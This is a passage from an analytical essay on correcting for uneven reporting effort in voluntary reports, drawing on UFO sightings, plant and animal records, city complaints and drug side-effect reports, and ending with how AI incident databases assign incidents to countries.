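Population overlaps with the control too. If people in towns file more reports of every kind, the population coefficient can absorb most of that difference, leaving little for the explained-case coefficient to capture. The control also has the wrong form for its purpose. If willingness to report multiplies explained and unexplained cases by the same factor, the natural covariate is the log of the explained-case density, but the researchers used the density itself.

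The thoroughness of investigators is a further problem, because the more cases they explain, the fewer remain unexplained. Greater willingness to report, however, increases the number of cases in both classes. The two effects could partly cancel, leaving a coefficient near zero even if both are large.

The model's errors suggest that it is missing something like reporting effort. It predicted too many unexplained cases around Lyon, Bordeaux and Toulouse, where there were also few explained cases. City lights could reduce both kinds of case by hiding planets and unexplained objects, but so could weaker reporting. The gendarmerie mainly polices the countryside and small towns, so a witness in a large city may have been less likely to reach the right office.

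### Changes in what counts as unexplained

The share of cases that stayed unexplained fell from 32% for sightings in the 1950s to about 25% in the 1980s and 1990s, 8% in the 2000s and 3% in the early 2010s. Laurent and colleagues point out that older files are rarely as complete as recent ones. The total number of cases rose from 32 in the 1960s to 691 in the 1970s. The space agency set up its investigation office in 1977, so at least part of that increase probably came from better recording.

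GEIPAN also changed its rules for classifying cases. According to its *Procédure d'analyse des observations de phénomènes aérospatiaux non identifiés (PAN)* (2008), the distinction between "unexplained" and "too little information" had been extremely unclear. Many cases had too much material to count as poorly documented, but investigators had not checked every plausible explanation. The new procedure graded each case by how strange it was and how much reliable information supported it.

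GEIPAN lists 155 results from re-examining cases it had once called unexplained, and only four kept that status. Many of the others turned out to be Venus, the Moon, lasers, balloons or aircraft, and many more were reclassified as having too little information. By April 2025, GEIPAN counted 102 unexplained cases among 3,208. At most 102 of the 381 points in the 2015 model can therefore still count as unexplained, and fewer if any of the 102 are later cases.

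If investigators reclassified the same proportion of cases everywhere, only the model's intercept would change. But sightings in dense areas may be easier to explain, because there may be more witnesses to interview and more flight records to check. That would lower the population exponent for unexplained cases. A French catalogue from the 1970s provides some evidence of such a difference. *A Review on the Relation between Population Density and UFO Sightings* (Plaza del Olmo, 2015) describes an analysis by J. P. Rospars in which explained and unexplained cases had similar distributions across departments, but differed strongly in the population density of the communes where they occurred.

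### Why reports grow more slowly than population

Plaza del Olmo mainly discusses a dispute that began in 1966, when Jacques Vallée concluded from French reports of UFO landings that they were most common where few people lived. Vallée took this as a sign that some intelligence was avoiding populated places. Some later researchers found the opposite, and others agreed with him only for certain kinds of report.

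Much of the disagreement arose because some researchers used the number of reports and others used reports per head. When Plaza del Olmo recalculated the correlations, the number of reports rose with population in every dataset, while reports per head usually fell with density. Both patterns occur if reports grow as population to a power between zero and one. His estimates of that power ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across catalogues from France, Spain and the United States. Of the 159 original landings, 46 were in relatively densely populated areas covering about 26% of France. An even scatter would have put 41 there, so the map did not support the idea that landings avoided people.

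A catalogue of Spanish and Portuguese landing reports that investigators had explained gave an exponent of 0.7, in the same range as the other catalogues. The low exponent can therefore be explained without assuming anything specific to mysterious objects. City lights might lower the event rate per person by hiding faint objects, or people in cities may see just as much but report less of it.

The way researchers count cases can also lower the exponent. Suppose everyone in view of an event has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 40% with 50 people in view and 99% with 500. A database that merges reports of the same event would then have only about 2.5 times as many cases where ten times as many people are in view, even though city and country people behave identically. It is uncertain how much this matters in France. Among the cases with too little information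 to judge, 80% had only one or two witnesses, so many events probably came close to going unreported.

Surveys suggest that reporting rates could vary widely. According to the Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada's *Report of the Sky Canada Project* (2025), a quarter of respondents to an online survey said they had seen an unidentified aerial phenomenon. Only 10% had reported their sightings, and 40% of all respondents would not know whom to contact. If the reporting probability were 10% in the countryside and 3.5% in a town ten times as dense, that difference alone would produce the French exponent, even if people saw the same things in both places. A national average cannot show whether reporting varies that much.

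*Extrinsic Factors in UFO-Reporting* (Saunders, 1975) found more direct signs of reporting effort in 18,122 reports from 3,053 US counties. Population was the best predictor, but counties with more high-school graduates and more newspapers also had more reports. Montgomery County, Ohio, the home of the US Air Force's UFO investigation, Project Blue Book, had the highest count, 598, which was several times what the other variables predicted. Plaza del Olmo describes a similar effect around local UFO groups in Spain.

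Saunders also found that reports rose faster than population, which seems to contradict Plaza del Olmo. He suggested that one report encourages others. But his method could produce this result by itself. He used the log of reports plus one because many counties had no reports. A tenfold rise from 0.1 to 1 expected report increases this quantity by about 0.6, while a tenfold rise from 10 to 100 increases it by 2.2. The curve therefore steepens even when reports are proportional to population.

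The largest American analysis also gives an exponent below one. *Mapping Public Reports of Unidentified Aerial Phenomena Across America* (Posard, Gromis and Lee, 2023), a study for the research organisation RAND, analysed 101,151 reports from 1998 to 2022 across 12,783 towns and other places. Members of the public had submitted the reports to the National UFO Reporting Center (NUFORC), a private organisation. The study used a negative binomial model with population as the offset, and included places with no reports. Each one-unit increase in log population density multiplied reports per head by 0.772, so a place ten times as dense had about 0.55 times as many reports per head.

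To check the model, they reassigned the sightings at random among places of similar population and refitted it. This should have removed any effect of a place's surroundings, but the density ratio was still 0.818. Being within 60 km of a large airport still appeared to reduce reports per head by 18%, compared with 17% in the real data.

The offset is a likely reason, because it fixes the population exponent at one. If reports actually grow more slowly than population, large places have fewer reports per person than the model predicts, and any covariate that is common in large places will appear to lower the rate. Posard and colleagues suggest that people near airports are more familiar with aircraft and so less likely to report them. That may be true, but the airport coefficient is weak evidence for it, because random reassignment gave almost the same coefficient.

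### Aircraft and dark skies

Some of these covariates probably cause sightings. GEIPAN has identified about two-thirds of its published cases, often as planets, balloons or aircraft, so many witnesses were looking at a real object they did not recognise. More such objects and a better view of them should produce more reports. Medina, Brewer and Kirkpatrick (2023) tested this idea in *An environmental analysis of public UAP sightings and sky view potential*, using 98,724 NUFORC reports from 2001 to 2020. They compared the number of reports from each US county with the number expected from its population, using a model that allowed for similarities between neighbouring counties.

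Each increase of one standard deviation in light pollution reduced reports by 7.7%, and the same increase in airport density raised them by 9.9%. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. Tree cover probably reduced reports and military land probably raised them, but both effects were small and uncertain. Medina and colleagues conclude that people report more sightings where they have more opportunity to see something.

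| Study | Treatment of population | Aircraft | Sky conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent and colleagues | Log density, exponent 0.54 | No clear effect of airports | No clear effect of sunshine |
| Posard and colleagues | Offset, plus log density | 20% more reports near military training airspace, 17% fewer near large airports | 1.6% more reports per extra percentage point of cloudy days |
| Medina and colleagues | Expected count from population | 9.9% more reports per standard deviation of airport density | 7.7% fewer per standard deviation of light pollution, no clear effect of cloud |

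The two American studies used the same database for mostly the same years, yet their airport results have opposite signs. Posard and colleagues counted only airports with long runways, while Medina and colleagues included heliports, seaplane bases and balloon ports. Neither study counted flights. The county model also did not control for population density, so its airport and light-pollution coefficients may include some of the effect of density.

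The findings on cloud count against the idea that a better view produces more reports. Medina and colleagues found no relationship, and Posard and colleagues found more reports in cloudier places, with about 17% more reports per head for ten extra percentage points of cloudy days. The Pacific Northwest may explain part of this increase, because it is cloudy and has many reports, and NUFORC is in Washington state, where more people may have heard of it. But without Washington and Oregon, the increase was still about 12%. Cloud might confuse witnesses as well as hide objects, but then the theory would fit either more or fewer reports in cloudier places.

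Medina and colleagues also argue that visibility would be unlikely to explain the spatial pattern of entirely invalid data. They assume that the psychological and social causes of reporting are the same everywhere, a condition the University of Utah's press release omits. If those causes vary, differences in reporting alone can produce a spatial pattern, and that pattern will match visibility if people in dark, open country are more willing to report. The researchers mention several possible differences, including poor internet access in rural areas before 2010, uneven knowledge of NUFORC, and the fame of Roswell and Area 51.

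The best evidence for a real cause comes from military operations areas, the airspace where military aircraft train. Places within 30 km of one had 20% more reports per head than places 30 to 60 km away. There was no further decline beyond 60 km, which makes sense if people must be fairly close to see the aircraft. The increase was still 18% without Washington and Oregon, and it almost disappeared when the researchers reassigned sightings at random. Because the comparison is between places fairly near each other, broad regional differences in culture or internet access are a less likely explanation.

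Places within 30 km of an Air Force base had 16% fewer reports per head than places 30 to 60 km away, although one might expect more if aircraft cause sightings. A plausible explanation is that people near a base recognise the aircraft and people near training airspace do not. If so, aircraft can raise the number of confusing sights while familiarity lowers the chance of a report, and the coefficient combines both effects. Posard and colleagues describe their results as associations and make no causal claim.

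Timing could separate these explanations better than location. Training airspace is not always active, and local reporting habits should not change much from day to day, so if aircraft are responsible, reports should rise on active days. Posard and colleagues could not test this because they found no public record of past activity. The effect of light pollution could be tested with existing data, because NUFORC's entries usually include an approximate time. City lights should reduce sightings at night but not during the day. If daytime reports per head were also lower in brightly lit counties, something other than light pollution would have to explain the daytime difference.

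## Corrections checked against independent data

Ecologists and researchers who study city complaint lines have proposed several corrections for reporting effort, and they have tested some of them against data that did not depend on voluntary reports. Trees, moose and damaged streets are easier to check than the French map of unexplained sightings, because people can inspect them in person, while nobody can compare the map with a true count of what was in the sky.

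### Predicting at one common level of access

One correction uses the reports alone. Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, fit the usual log-linear model with environmental covariates and two bias covariates, the distances to the nearest main road and the nearest urban area. They then set both distances to zero everywhere, so the map shows the expected number of records if every place were beside a main road and an urban area.

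Suppose the expected number of records in the fitted model falls by 20% with each kilometre from a road. At 5 km, it is about a third of what it would be beside the road, so the correction triples the prediction there. Setting every distance to 10 km instead of zero would not affect comparisons between places, because it would multiply all the predictions by the same factor.

The bias covariates must capture differences in reporting without affecting the plants themselves, and their effect on reporting must be the same in every environment. If rangers near roads recorded plants mainly in wet forest, for example, the effect of rainfall on the records would depend on distance to a road. Warton and colleagues warn that no method could then recover an unbiased response to rainfall.

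They tested the correction on 62 species of trees and shrubs near Sydney. The models used only incidental sightings, while the test data came from systematic surveys that recorded absences as well as presences. The researchers divided the region into squares 32 km wide, fitted each model on four-fifths of the squares and predicted the survey results in the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen site with the species has a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen site without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on how the sites are ranked, so it suits a model that can estimate only relative intensity.

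The correction improved predictions for 52 of the 62 species, although the average gain was small. For the other ten, ignoring reporting effort worked better. The correction barely helped with *Eucalyptus apiculata*, possibly because this tree has too few records to estimate the effect of roads. The scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the survey data to choose how strongly each model should shrink its coefficients. They did this for every method, so it should affect comparisons between methods less.

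Setting the distance to a road to a single value also removes any real effect of roads. Suppose a weed that spreads along roadsides is three times as common near roads, and people there are twice as likely to report it. The records are six times as dense near roads, but the corrected map shows no difference. The true ratio is three, so the raw map is off by a factor of two and the corrected map by a factor of three. If people near roads were instead ten times as likely to report the weed, the raw map would be off by a factor of ten and the corrected map still by a factor of three.

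In the earlier notation, the true slope for a shared covariate is β_v, the raw map's slope is β_v + δ_v, and the corrected map's slope is zero. The correction therefore helps with that covariate only if δ_v is larger than β_v in absolute value, that is, if the covariate affects reporting more strongly than it affects events. An analyst with only the reports can't check this.

Chauvier-Mendes, Pollock and colleagues (2024), in *Transnational conservation to anticipate future plant shifts in Europe*, applied the same correction in the European Alps, where their 6.7 million plant records were concentrated in Switzerland and France. They added a third bias covariate, the number of records of all plant species in each 100-metre cell, and set all three to zero for prediction. This count measures recording activity more directly than distance to a road does, but it also rises where more plants grow,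 so it may be a shared covariate.

### Pooling reports with surveys

A survey can separate events from reporting because the surveyors record where they found nothing. If they visit more plots near a city, they record more presences but also more absences, so the share of plots with the species does not rise. A survey can also give absolute numbers. Under the Poisson model, a plot of area a contains at least one individual with probability 1 − e^(−aλ). If 39% of one-hectare plots contain a certain tree, there are about 0.5 of these trees per hectare.

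Surveys are expensive, though, and rare species turn up in few plots. Fithian and colleagues therefore fit a single model to the surveys and the opportunistic records of many species. For species k, they assume

log λ_k(z) = α_k + β_k x(z)

log s_k(z) = γ_k + δ w(z)

The survey results depend only on the first line, and the records depend on the sum of the two. Some covariates can appear in both x and w. The coefficient δ has no subscript because the model assumes that reporting falls with distance from Sydney, for example, by the same proportion for every species.

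| Unknown | Data that determine it |
|---|---|
| α_k, the abundance of species k | Surveys of species k |
| β_k, its response to the environment | Surveys of species k, and also its records once δ is known |
| δ, the shared pattern of reporting | The difference between records and surveys, combined across species |
| γ_k, the overall level of reporting for species k | Records of species k compared with its surveys |

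Suppose records of one tree are ten times as dense near the city as inland, but surveys find the tree only twice as common near the city. People must then be five times as likely to report it there. If records of a second, unsurveyed tree are fifteen times as dense near the city, and the same reporting bias applies, that tree should be about three times as common there. Its absolute numbers remain unknown, because people may report some species more readily than others. The fitted model suggests that people put more effort into reporting the rarer eucalypts.

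Fithian and colleagues simulated two environmental covariates, one that had a correlation of 0.95 with the bias covariate and one that was uncorrelated with it. A single species' records were enough to estimate the effect of the uncorrelated covariate precisely, but almost all the usable information about the correlated one came from that species' surveys. Adding data on other species allowed the researchers to estimate δ well, and the first species' records then became informative about both covariates.

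Their real data covered 36 eucalypt species, with 32,612 survey sites and an average of 764 opportunistic records per species. Four species occurred at fewer than 20 survey sites. The researchers held out whole blocks of land, about 31 by 37 km, and predicted the survey results there. They published scores for 23 species, each with 1,000 survey sites available for training. For 21 of the 23, pooling data across all species gave a higher AUC than using only that species' survey data, with an average gain of about 0.025. The benefit was greatest when survey data were scarce. For *Eucalyptus punctata*, the pooled model ranked sites about as well with none of the species' survey data as with all of it.

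The assumption of a shared reporting pattern was only roughly true. Even after the shared adjustment, *E. punctata* had more coastal records than the model predicted, perhaps because it grows around Sydney. Surveyors could also have overlooked some trees. Missing the same fraction everywhere would make only α_k too low, but missing a larger fraction in dense forest would also bias β_k. This is probably a minor problem for eucalypts, which are hard to miss.

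*Identifying and correcting spatial bias in opportunistic citizen science data* (Cretois, Simmonds and colleagues, 2021) compared public sightings of moose, roe deer and wild reindeer in southern Norway with the locations of about 500 animals fitted with tracking collars. Reindeer sightings were on average 3.6 km from a road, while the tracked reindeer were 8.3 km away. Moose sightings and tracked moose were almost equally far from roads, at 741 and 757 metres, but the sightings were much closer to settlements, at 3.7 km compared with 6.8 km. Distance to roads would therefore be a useful bias covariate for reindeer but nearly useless for moose, even though observers reported both species on the same website.

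The researchers fitted a logistic regression to distinguish sightings from tracked locations, using roads, settlements, use of paths, forest cover and, except for reindeer, human population. They used it to estimate where observers were likely to see an animal. They then compared the habitat at each sighting with the habitat at random points drawn mainly from those places, instead of from the animals' whole range.

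For moose, the correction raised the correlation between the sightings map and the tracking map from −0.42 to 0.47. The uncorrected map had been misleading, since it tended to show more moose where tracking showed fewer. For reindeer, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.95. The roe deer map, which had a correlation of 0.65 without correction, did not improve. Some individual coefficients also did not improve, and the estimated effects of altitude and farmland sometimes moved further from the tracking results.

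These correlations probably overstate how well the correction would work elsewhere, because the researchers used the same tracking data to build and test it. A stricter test would estimate observers' habits in one region and check the map in another. A simulation in the same study gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers knew the true coefficients. The simulated animals avoided roads, with a coefficient of 4.5 for distance from roads, while the observers stayed near roads. The uncorrected estimate was −2.1, which wrongly implied that the animals preferred to be near roads, and the corrected estimate was 3.7. The tracking data made it possible to correct for distance from roads, which affected both the animals and the observers.

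City inspections can serve the same purpose. New York's 311 service takes complaints about streets, parks, rats and other problems. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 9.6 million of these complaints from 2021 to 2023 with about a million inspection ratings. Complaints prompt some inspections, and including those would have brought the reporting bias into the reference data. The city's rodent data do not distinguish these inspections from scheduled ones, so the researchers kept a rodent inspection only if many other buildings in the same census tract were inspected that week.

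The researchers trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six. With complaints and inspections together, the predicted ratings correlated at 0.53 with the inspectors' ratings, compared with 0.10 for complaints alone. Most of the improvement came from the inspections. Complaints helped predict conditions for rodents but added little for streets, parks, food safety or consumer protection. The 0.53 may also overstate the model's accuracy, because some ratings in the test period may have repeated ratings from the training period. They carried each rating forward until the next inspection, and the city rates a street only about once a year.

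The other 134 types of complaint had no inspections. For these, the model used the average reporting pattern of the five inspected types, much as Fithian and colleagues share δ across species. Balachandar and colleagues could test this step only with simulated ratings. The assumption behind it may be weak, since a tenant with rats and someone who passes a damaged park bench have different reasons to call.

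### Comparing one kind of report with another

Without a survey, reports of other things can show where people were looking. Most models of species records compare the places where people found a species with places chosen at random from the whole region. In *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) proposed using places where people had recorded similar species instead of random ones, a method called target-group background. If botanists rarely visit a valley, it will have few records of any plant, so the lack of records for one species is only weak evidence that it doesn't grow there.

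Suppose the target species has intensity λ_A, the other species together have intensity λ_B, and all have the same reporting probability s at a given place. The target's share of the records there is

λ_A s / (λ_A s + λ_B s) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

The reporting probability cancels, so nobody has to measure it or know what causes it. The species can also differ in how readily people report them, as long as those differences are the same everywhere. But the share still depends on λ_B. In an example from Warton and colleagues, a plant occupies 20% of the cells in each of two habitats, one of which has twice as many species. Its share of all occurrences is 50% in the habitat with fewer species and 25% in the richer one, where it wrongly appears half as common. Around Sydney, the number of species varied more than tenfold.

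In the test on Sydney's trees and shrubs, predicting at a common level of access did better than target-group background for 40 species and worse for 22. The average difference between the methods was not statistically significant, because target-group background did much better for four of those 22 species, by about 10% in AUC.

In the eucalypt study, target-group background came second of the four methods, even though it used no surveys. Its AUC was on average about 0.01 below that of full pooling and about 0.015 above that of models using 1,000 survey sites alone. The version tested was crude, giving a cell with one record the same weight as a cell with hundreds. *Modelling the distribution of the tick Ixodes ricinus in England and Wales* applies the idea to reports from the public, using reports of other ticks for comparison. The researchers hope this will also reduce the effect of some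 groups being more willing than others to report ticks.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with spontaneous reports of side effects, because they don't know how many cases doctors and patients leave unreported. They often use the reporting odds ratio, which compares the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for others. Suppose drugs A and B have the same number of users. Users of A have 200 liver injuries and 1,000 rashes, and users of B have 100 liver injuries and 1,000 rashes. If doctors report 10% of the events with A and 2% of those with B, the reports are:

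| | Liver injuries | Rashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 100 |
| Drug B | 2 | 20 |

Drug A has ten times as many reports of liver injury as drug B but only twice as many injuries. The reporting odds ratio, (20/100) / (2/20) = 2, matches the true ratio of injuries. Each drug's reporting probability cancels, as each country's did in the earlier comparison of deepfake scams with robotaxi crashes. A tendency to report liver injuries more often than rashes also cancels if it is equally strong for both drugs. If doctors reported liver injuries at twice the assumed rates for both drugs, the counts would be 40 and 4, and the odds ratio would still be 2.

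Reporting rates no longer cancel out of the odds ratio when publicity raises reporting for one type of event with one drug. Suppose news stories about liver injuries from drug A make doctors three times as likely to report them, and nothing else changes. The count rises from 20 to 60, and the odds ratio rises from 2 to 6. If the stories were about liver injuries in general and tripled the reports for both drugs, the odds ratio would stay at 2. But an analyst who looked only at drug A would see its ratio of reported liver injuries to reported rashes triple and might conclude that the drug had become more dangerous.

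The comparison events can also distort the result, just as the number of other species can in target-group background. If users of A had 3,000 rashes instead of 1,000, there would be 300 rash reports and the odds ratio would fall to 0.67. Drug A would then look safer for the liver than B, although it still causes twice as many liver injuries. The usual 95% interval for the ratio in the table is also wide, from about 0.4 to 9, mainly because drug B has only two reports of liver injury. Regulators generally treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate a drug, and they look for other evidence before estimating its risk.

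### Repeat reports of the same problem

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports of the same problem, such as a fallen tree, to estimate how readily people report problems in each neighbourhood. After the first report, the city knows that the problem exists. The number of further reports then depends on how often people report such problems and how long this one remains open to reports.

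The basic estimate of the reporting rate is the number of repeat reports divided by the total time during which they could have arrived. Suppose a city follows 100 problems in one neighbourhood for ten days each after the first report and receives 200 repeat reports. The rate is 0.2 reports per problem per day. If reports arrive at a constant rate, the average wait for the first report is 1/0.2, or five days. If another neighbourhood with the same number of problems sends 50 repeat reports over the same period, its average wait is 20 days.

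The researchers start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a maximum period (100 days in the main analysis). The stopping time can depend on earlier reports, which is useful because a problem with many calls may be inspected sooner, but it must not depend on later ones. For example, if the researchers always stopped just before the second report, they would count zero repeats in every neighbourhood.

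The method also needs independent callers, a constant reporting rate and a city that links reports of the same problem. It suits potholes and fallen trees better than bedbugs in a block of flats, where neighbours are likely to talk. News articles about a single AI incident would raise the same difficulty.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. City staff had marked duplicates only among the 63% of requests that led to an inspection, so they discarded the other requests. They also removed repeat calls that they could identify as coming from the same person, leaving 81,638 incidents.

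For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, which are harder to notice, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Among smaller areas, reporting rates in downtown Manhattan were up to three times those in Queens for similar incidents. Rates were higher in denser or richer areas and in those with more white residents or college graduates. In Chicago, people also reported urgent problems faster, and reporting rates also differed substantially between neighbourhoods, but some demographic patterns were different.

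A simpler method would divide the number of incidents by the number of trees and treat a low ratio as a sign of weak reporting. In New York, that ratio had a slight negative relationship with the estimated reporting rate, so this method would have tended to rank neighbourhoods the wrong way round.

To correct a count of incidents, an analyst also needs to know how long problems last. A problem that lasts for time T and is reported at rate r has a probability of 1 − e^(−rT) of being reported at least once. If every problem lasted 100 days, people would report nearly all the hazardous trees in both boroughs, but only about 59% of the root problems in Manhattan and 36% of those in Queens. The roughly twofold difference in reporting rates would hardly affect a comparison of hazards, but it would make root problems look about 1.6 times as common in Manhattan as in Queens even if they were equally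 common.

In the main model, about 66% of incidents could never receive a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests or because officials had marked the tree as already reported, so repeat reports contain no information about how long those incidents waited for their first one. Repeat reports can also mislead when some incidents are more visible than others. If half the damaged trees in a neighbourhood stand on a main street and half behind a fence, most of the reported ones will be on the street, and their repeat reports will exaggerate how readily people report the ones behind the fence.

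The researchers checked the estimated delays using reports from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on an average day. Since the researchers knew roughly when the damage had happened, they could measure how long people took to report it over the next ten days. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay. The average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88 across the groups, but the correlation was only 0.20 for individual incidents.

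The low figure does not necessarily mean the model failed. The time at which someone passes a damaged tree and calls the city is partly random, so even a perfect model could predict only the average delay for each kind of incident. A more serious limitation is that the test included only damage that people reported within ten days. The test supports the estimated delays but cannot show how many damaged trees nobody reported.

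*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) tries to identify unreported events using reports from neighbouring areas. If a census tract has no flood reports but all its neighbours have some, it probably flooded too. The model assumes that neighbouring tracts tend to flood together and that nobody reports a flood that did not happen. In one version, the reporting probability also depends on the tract's demographics.

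For Hurricane Ida in 2021, the researchers fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had reported a flood. It predicted which tracts would report floods over the following days better than the comparison models did. It also estimated higher reporting rates in areas with more owner-occupied homes, whereas Liu et al. and Balachandar et al. found higher rates in areas with more renters. This difference may arise because people have different motives for reporting floods and trees, so a correction for one type of problem may not suit another.

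The later flood reports are not an independent check, because they come through the same reporting system. A model that had learned only which neighbourhoods complain most might predict them well. In Balachandar and colleagues' study, the model that used only complaints predicted complaints better than the pooled model did (a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24), but was far worse at predicting what inspectors found.

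## AI incident counts by region

An AI incident can involve several countries, unlike a damaged street tree, which stands in one place and is usually reported by people nearby. An analyst who compares regions must therefore first decide how to assign each incident to a region. The region could be where the harm occurred, where people used the system, where the developer is based, or where a journalist published the report.

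### Four meanings of region

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which spread through messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in its analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents.

The harm occurred in Spain, where the students also used the app, but an online app can be available in dozens of countries. The developer's base is harder to establish, which is a common problem with deepfakes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that AIID incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involve deepfakes. Jiao and colleagues cite an article from Reuters, which has its headquarters in London. Depending on the definition, this one incident could count towards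 Spain, many countries, no known country or the United Kingdom.

The databases record different parts of this information:

| Meaning of region | AIAAIC | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm fell | Country field, which also covers origin | Harmed parties, but no country | Country where the event "occurred" |
| Where people used the system | Deployer's name | Deployer's name | Same country label |
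| Where the developer is based | Developer's name | Developer's name | Outside the country label |
| Where the report appeared | No field | Web domain of each article | Articles attached to the entry |

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that AIAAIC's country field can refer to an incident's geographic origin, its main extent, or both. In one 2024 case, Microsoft's Copilot invented comments by Vladimir Putin on the death of Alexei Navalny. The developer is American and the false comments concerned Russia, but AIAAIC filed the case under "Global".

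A language model assigns AIM's country label after reading the top three articles about an event, each from a different outlet. The OECD ranks articles by their outlet's standing in its own country, partly to represent different countries fairly. The model assigns the label when the entry first appears, so a later article that identifies the victims' country may not change it. These choices also affect datasets that pool AIM with other databases. Of the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected, 1,143 came from AIM, so a regional breakdown of that collection would mostly follow AIM's labels.

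The right measure of exposure depends on whether region means where the harm occurred or where the developer is based. For harm in Spain, the relevant exposure is AI use in Spain, while for incidents involving American developers' systems, it is the worldwide use of those systems. Dividing American developers' incidents by the US population would count failures in Spain, India and Brazil against a population that mostly wasn't involved in them.

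### Where the recorded incidents are

Agarwal and Nene examined 905 AIAAIC incidents as of 5 May 2024. The United States had 424 (46.9%), the United Kingdom 59 (6.5%) and China 53 (5.9%). Agarwal and Nene round these three countries' combined share from 59% to 60%. India had 21 incidents and Canada 18. Another 26 were labeled "USA; Global", and including them would raise the US share to just under half.

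Agarwal and Nene had to rely on indirect evidence for the AIID, which had 657 incidents on the same date. The eight outlets with the most reports were all American or British, led by the *Guardian* with 143. The six companies named among the top deployers (Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise) were all American. Agarwal and Nene conclude that AIID reports come mainly from American and European newspapers and that the incidents mostly involve American companies' systems.

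Both conclusions are plausible, but these lists cover too few developers and outlets to establish them. The six companies account for at most 156 incidents, or 24% of the total. The eight outlets supplied 632 reports, while the database held 4,743 when Richards and colleagues downloaded it ten months later. A full count would require identifying the country of every developer and outlet.

These shares are more than two years old, and the AIID has since more than doubled in size. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, still lists the over-representation of large, English-speaking AI actors among its limitations, but this is a judgement about the sources, not a new estimate of each country's share. The shares can also change quickly. Because Atherton searched old local coverage, Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, accounted for about a tenth of the AIID's new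 entries for May to July 2026.

### Population as a predictor

Population density was the strongest predictor of reports in the sightings models, but population is a much worse predictor of AI incident counts. India has about 35 times as many people as Canada but only three more AIAAIC incidents. If incidents grew with population as the French sightings did, with an exponent of 0.54, India would have about seven times as many as Canada. The United States has about 20 times as many incidents as India and less than a quarter of the people, so it has more than 80 times as many incidents per person.

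These comparisons cannot provide a new exponent because the published table includes only the countries with the most incidents. A small country would appear in it with twenty incidents but not with one.

Still, the analogy will probably fail. Someone has to be nearby to see a light in the sky, so whether it is reported depends partly on the local population. But a journalist in London can report on an app in Spain, and an AIID contributor in California can submit the article. Reporting effort therefore depends on the links between countries as well as on conditions inside each one. Population density may also affect the risk from robotaxis, but it does not make a chatbot conversation more dangerous.

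### News coverage as a measure of reporting effort

The number of articles about AI in each country has problems as a measure of reporting effort, though it may seem more direct because the databases depend on the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a large collection of articles that shows both the measure's appeal and its problems.

The researchers searched a global news index for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, using 41 terms related to AI, and found about 1.2 million links from 30 countries. They kept national news outlets with a suitable political-bias rating, then tried to download the text. Paywalls and missing pages blocked most downloads. The final collection had 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries, or 3.5% of the original links. A language model found negative impacts of AI in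 16,312 of them.

Each step can change a country's apparent news supply. Newspapers in Portuguese or Japanese do not count. A country where most newspapers charge readers will appear to have less news than one where most are free, even though AIID contributors with subscriptions can submit paywalled articles too.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. American outlets published 7,893 (64%) of the 12,385 articles that described negative impacts. Using this collection to correct the AIID would be partly circular. The researchers took 31 of their 40 search terms from *New York Times* coverage and the other nine from articles in the AIID, so the collection favours stories like those the AIID already has.

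The mix of risks also varied between countries. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each risk. An article could mention more than one.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
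| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

The differences were statistically significant for every risk category except privacy and security. But the test treats articles as independent, although outlets often follow one another or print the same agency story. A different selection of newspapers could also reorder the countries. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets, compared with 20.2% for the United States as a whole, and that gap is larger than the one between India and Israel.

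In the 27-country collection, content-safety risks, such as sexual or violent material, appeared in 15.6% of articles from the Middle East and 6.2% of those from Asia. Smaller regional differences in that study are less reliable because the language model's labels often disagreed with the researchers' own. The labels scored an average of 0.60 across all risk categories, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers analysed only the six categories that the model detected reasonably well.

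Both studies measure coverage rather than incidents. An article can discuss a forecast, a law or a general fear without reporting an incident. In the larger study, which covered 27 countries, about 7% of the 16,312 articles mentioned existential risks, such as the end of humanity.

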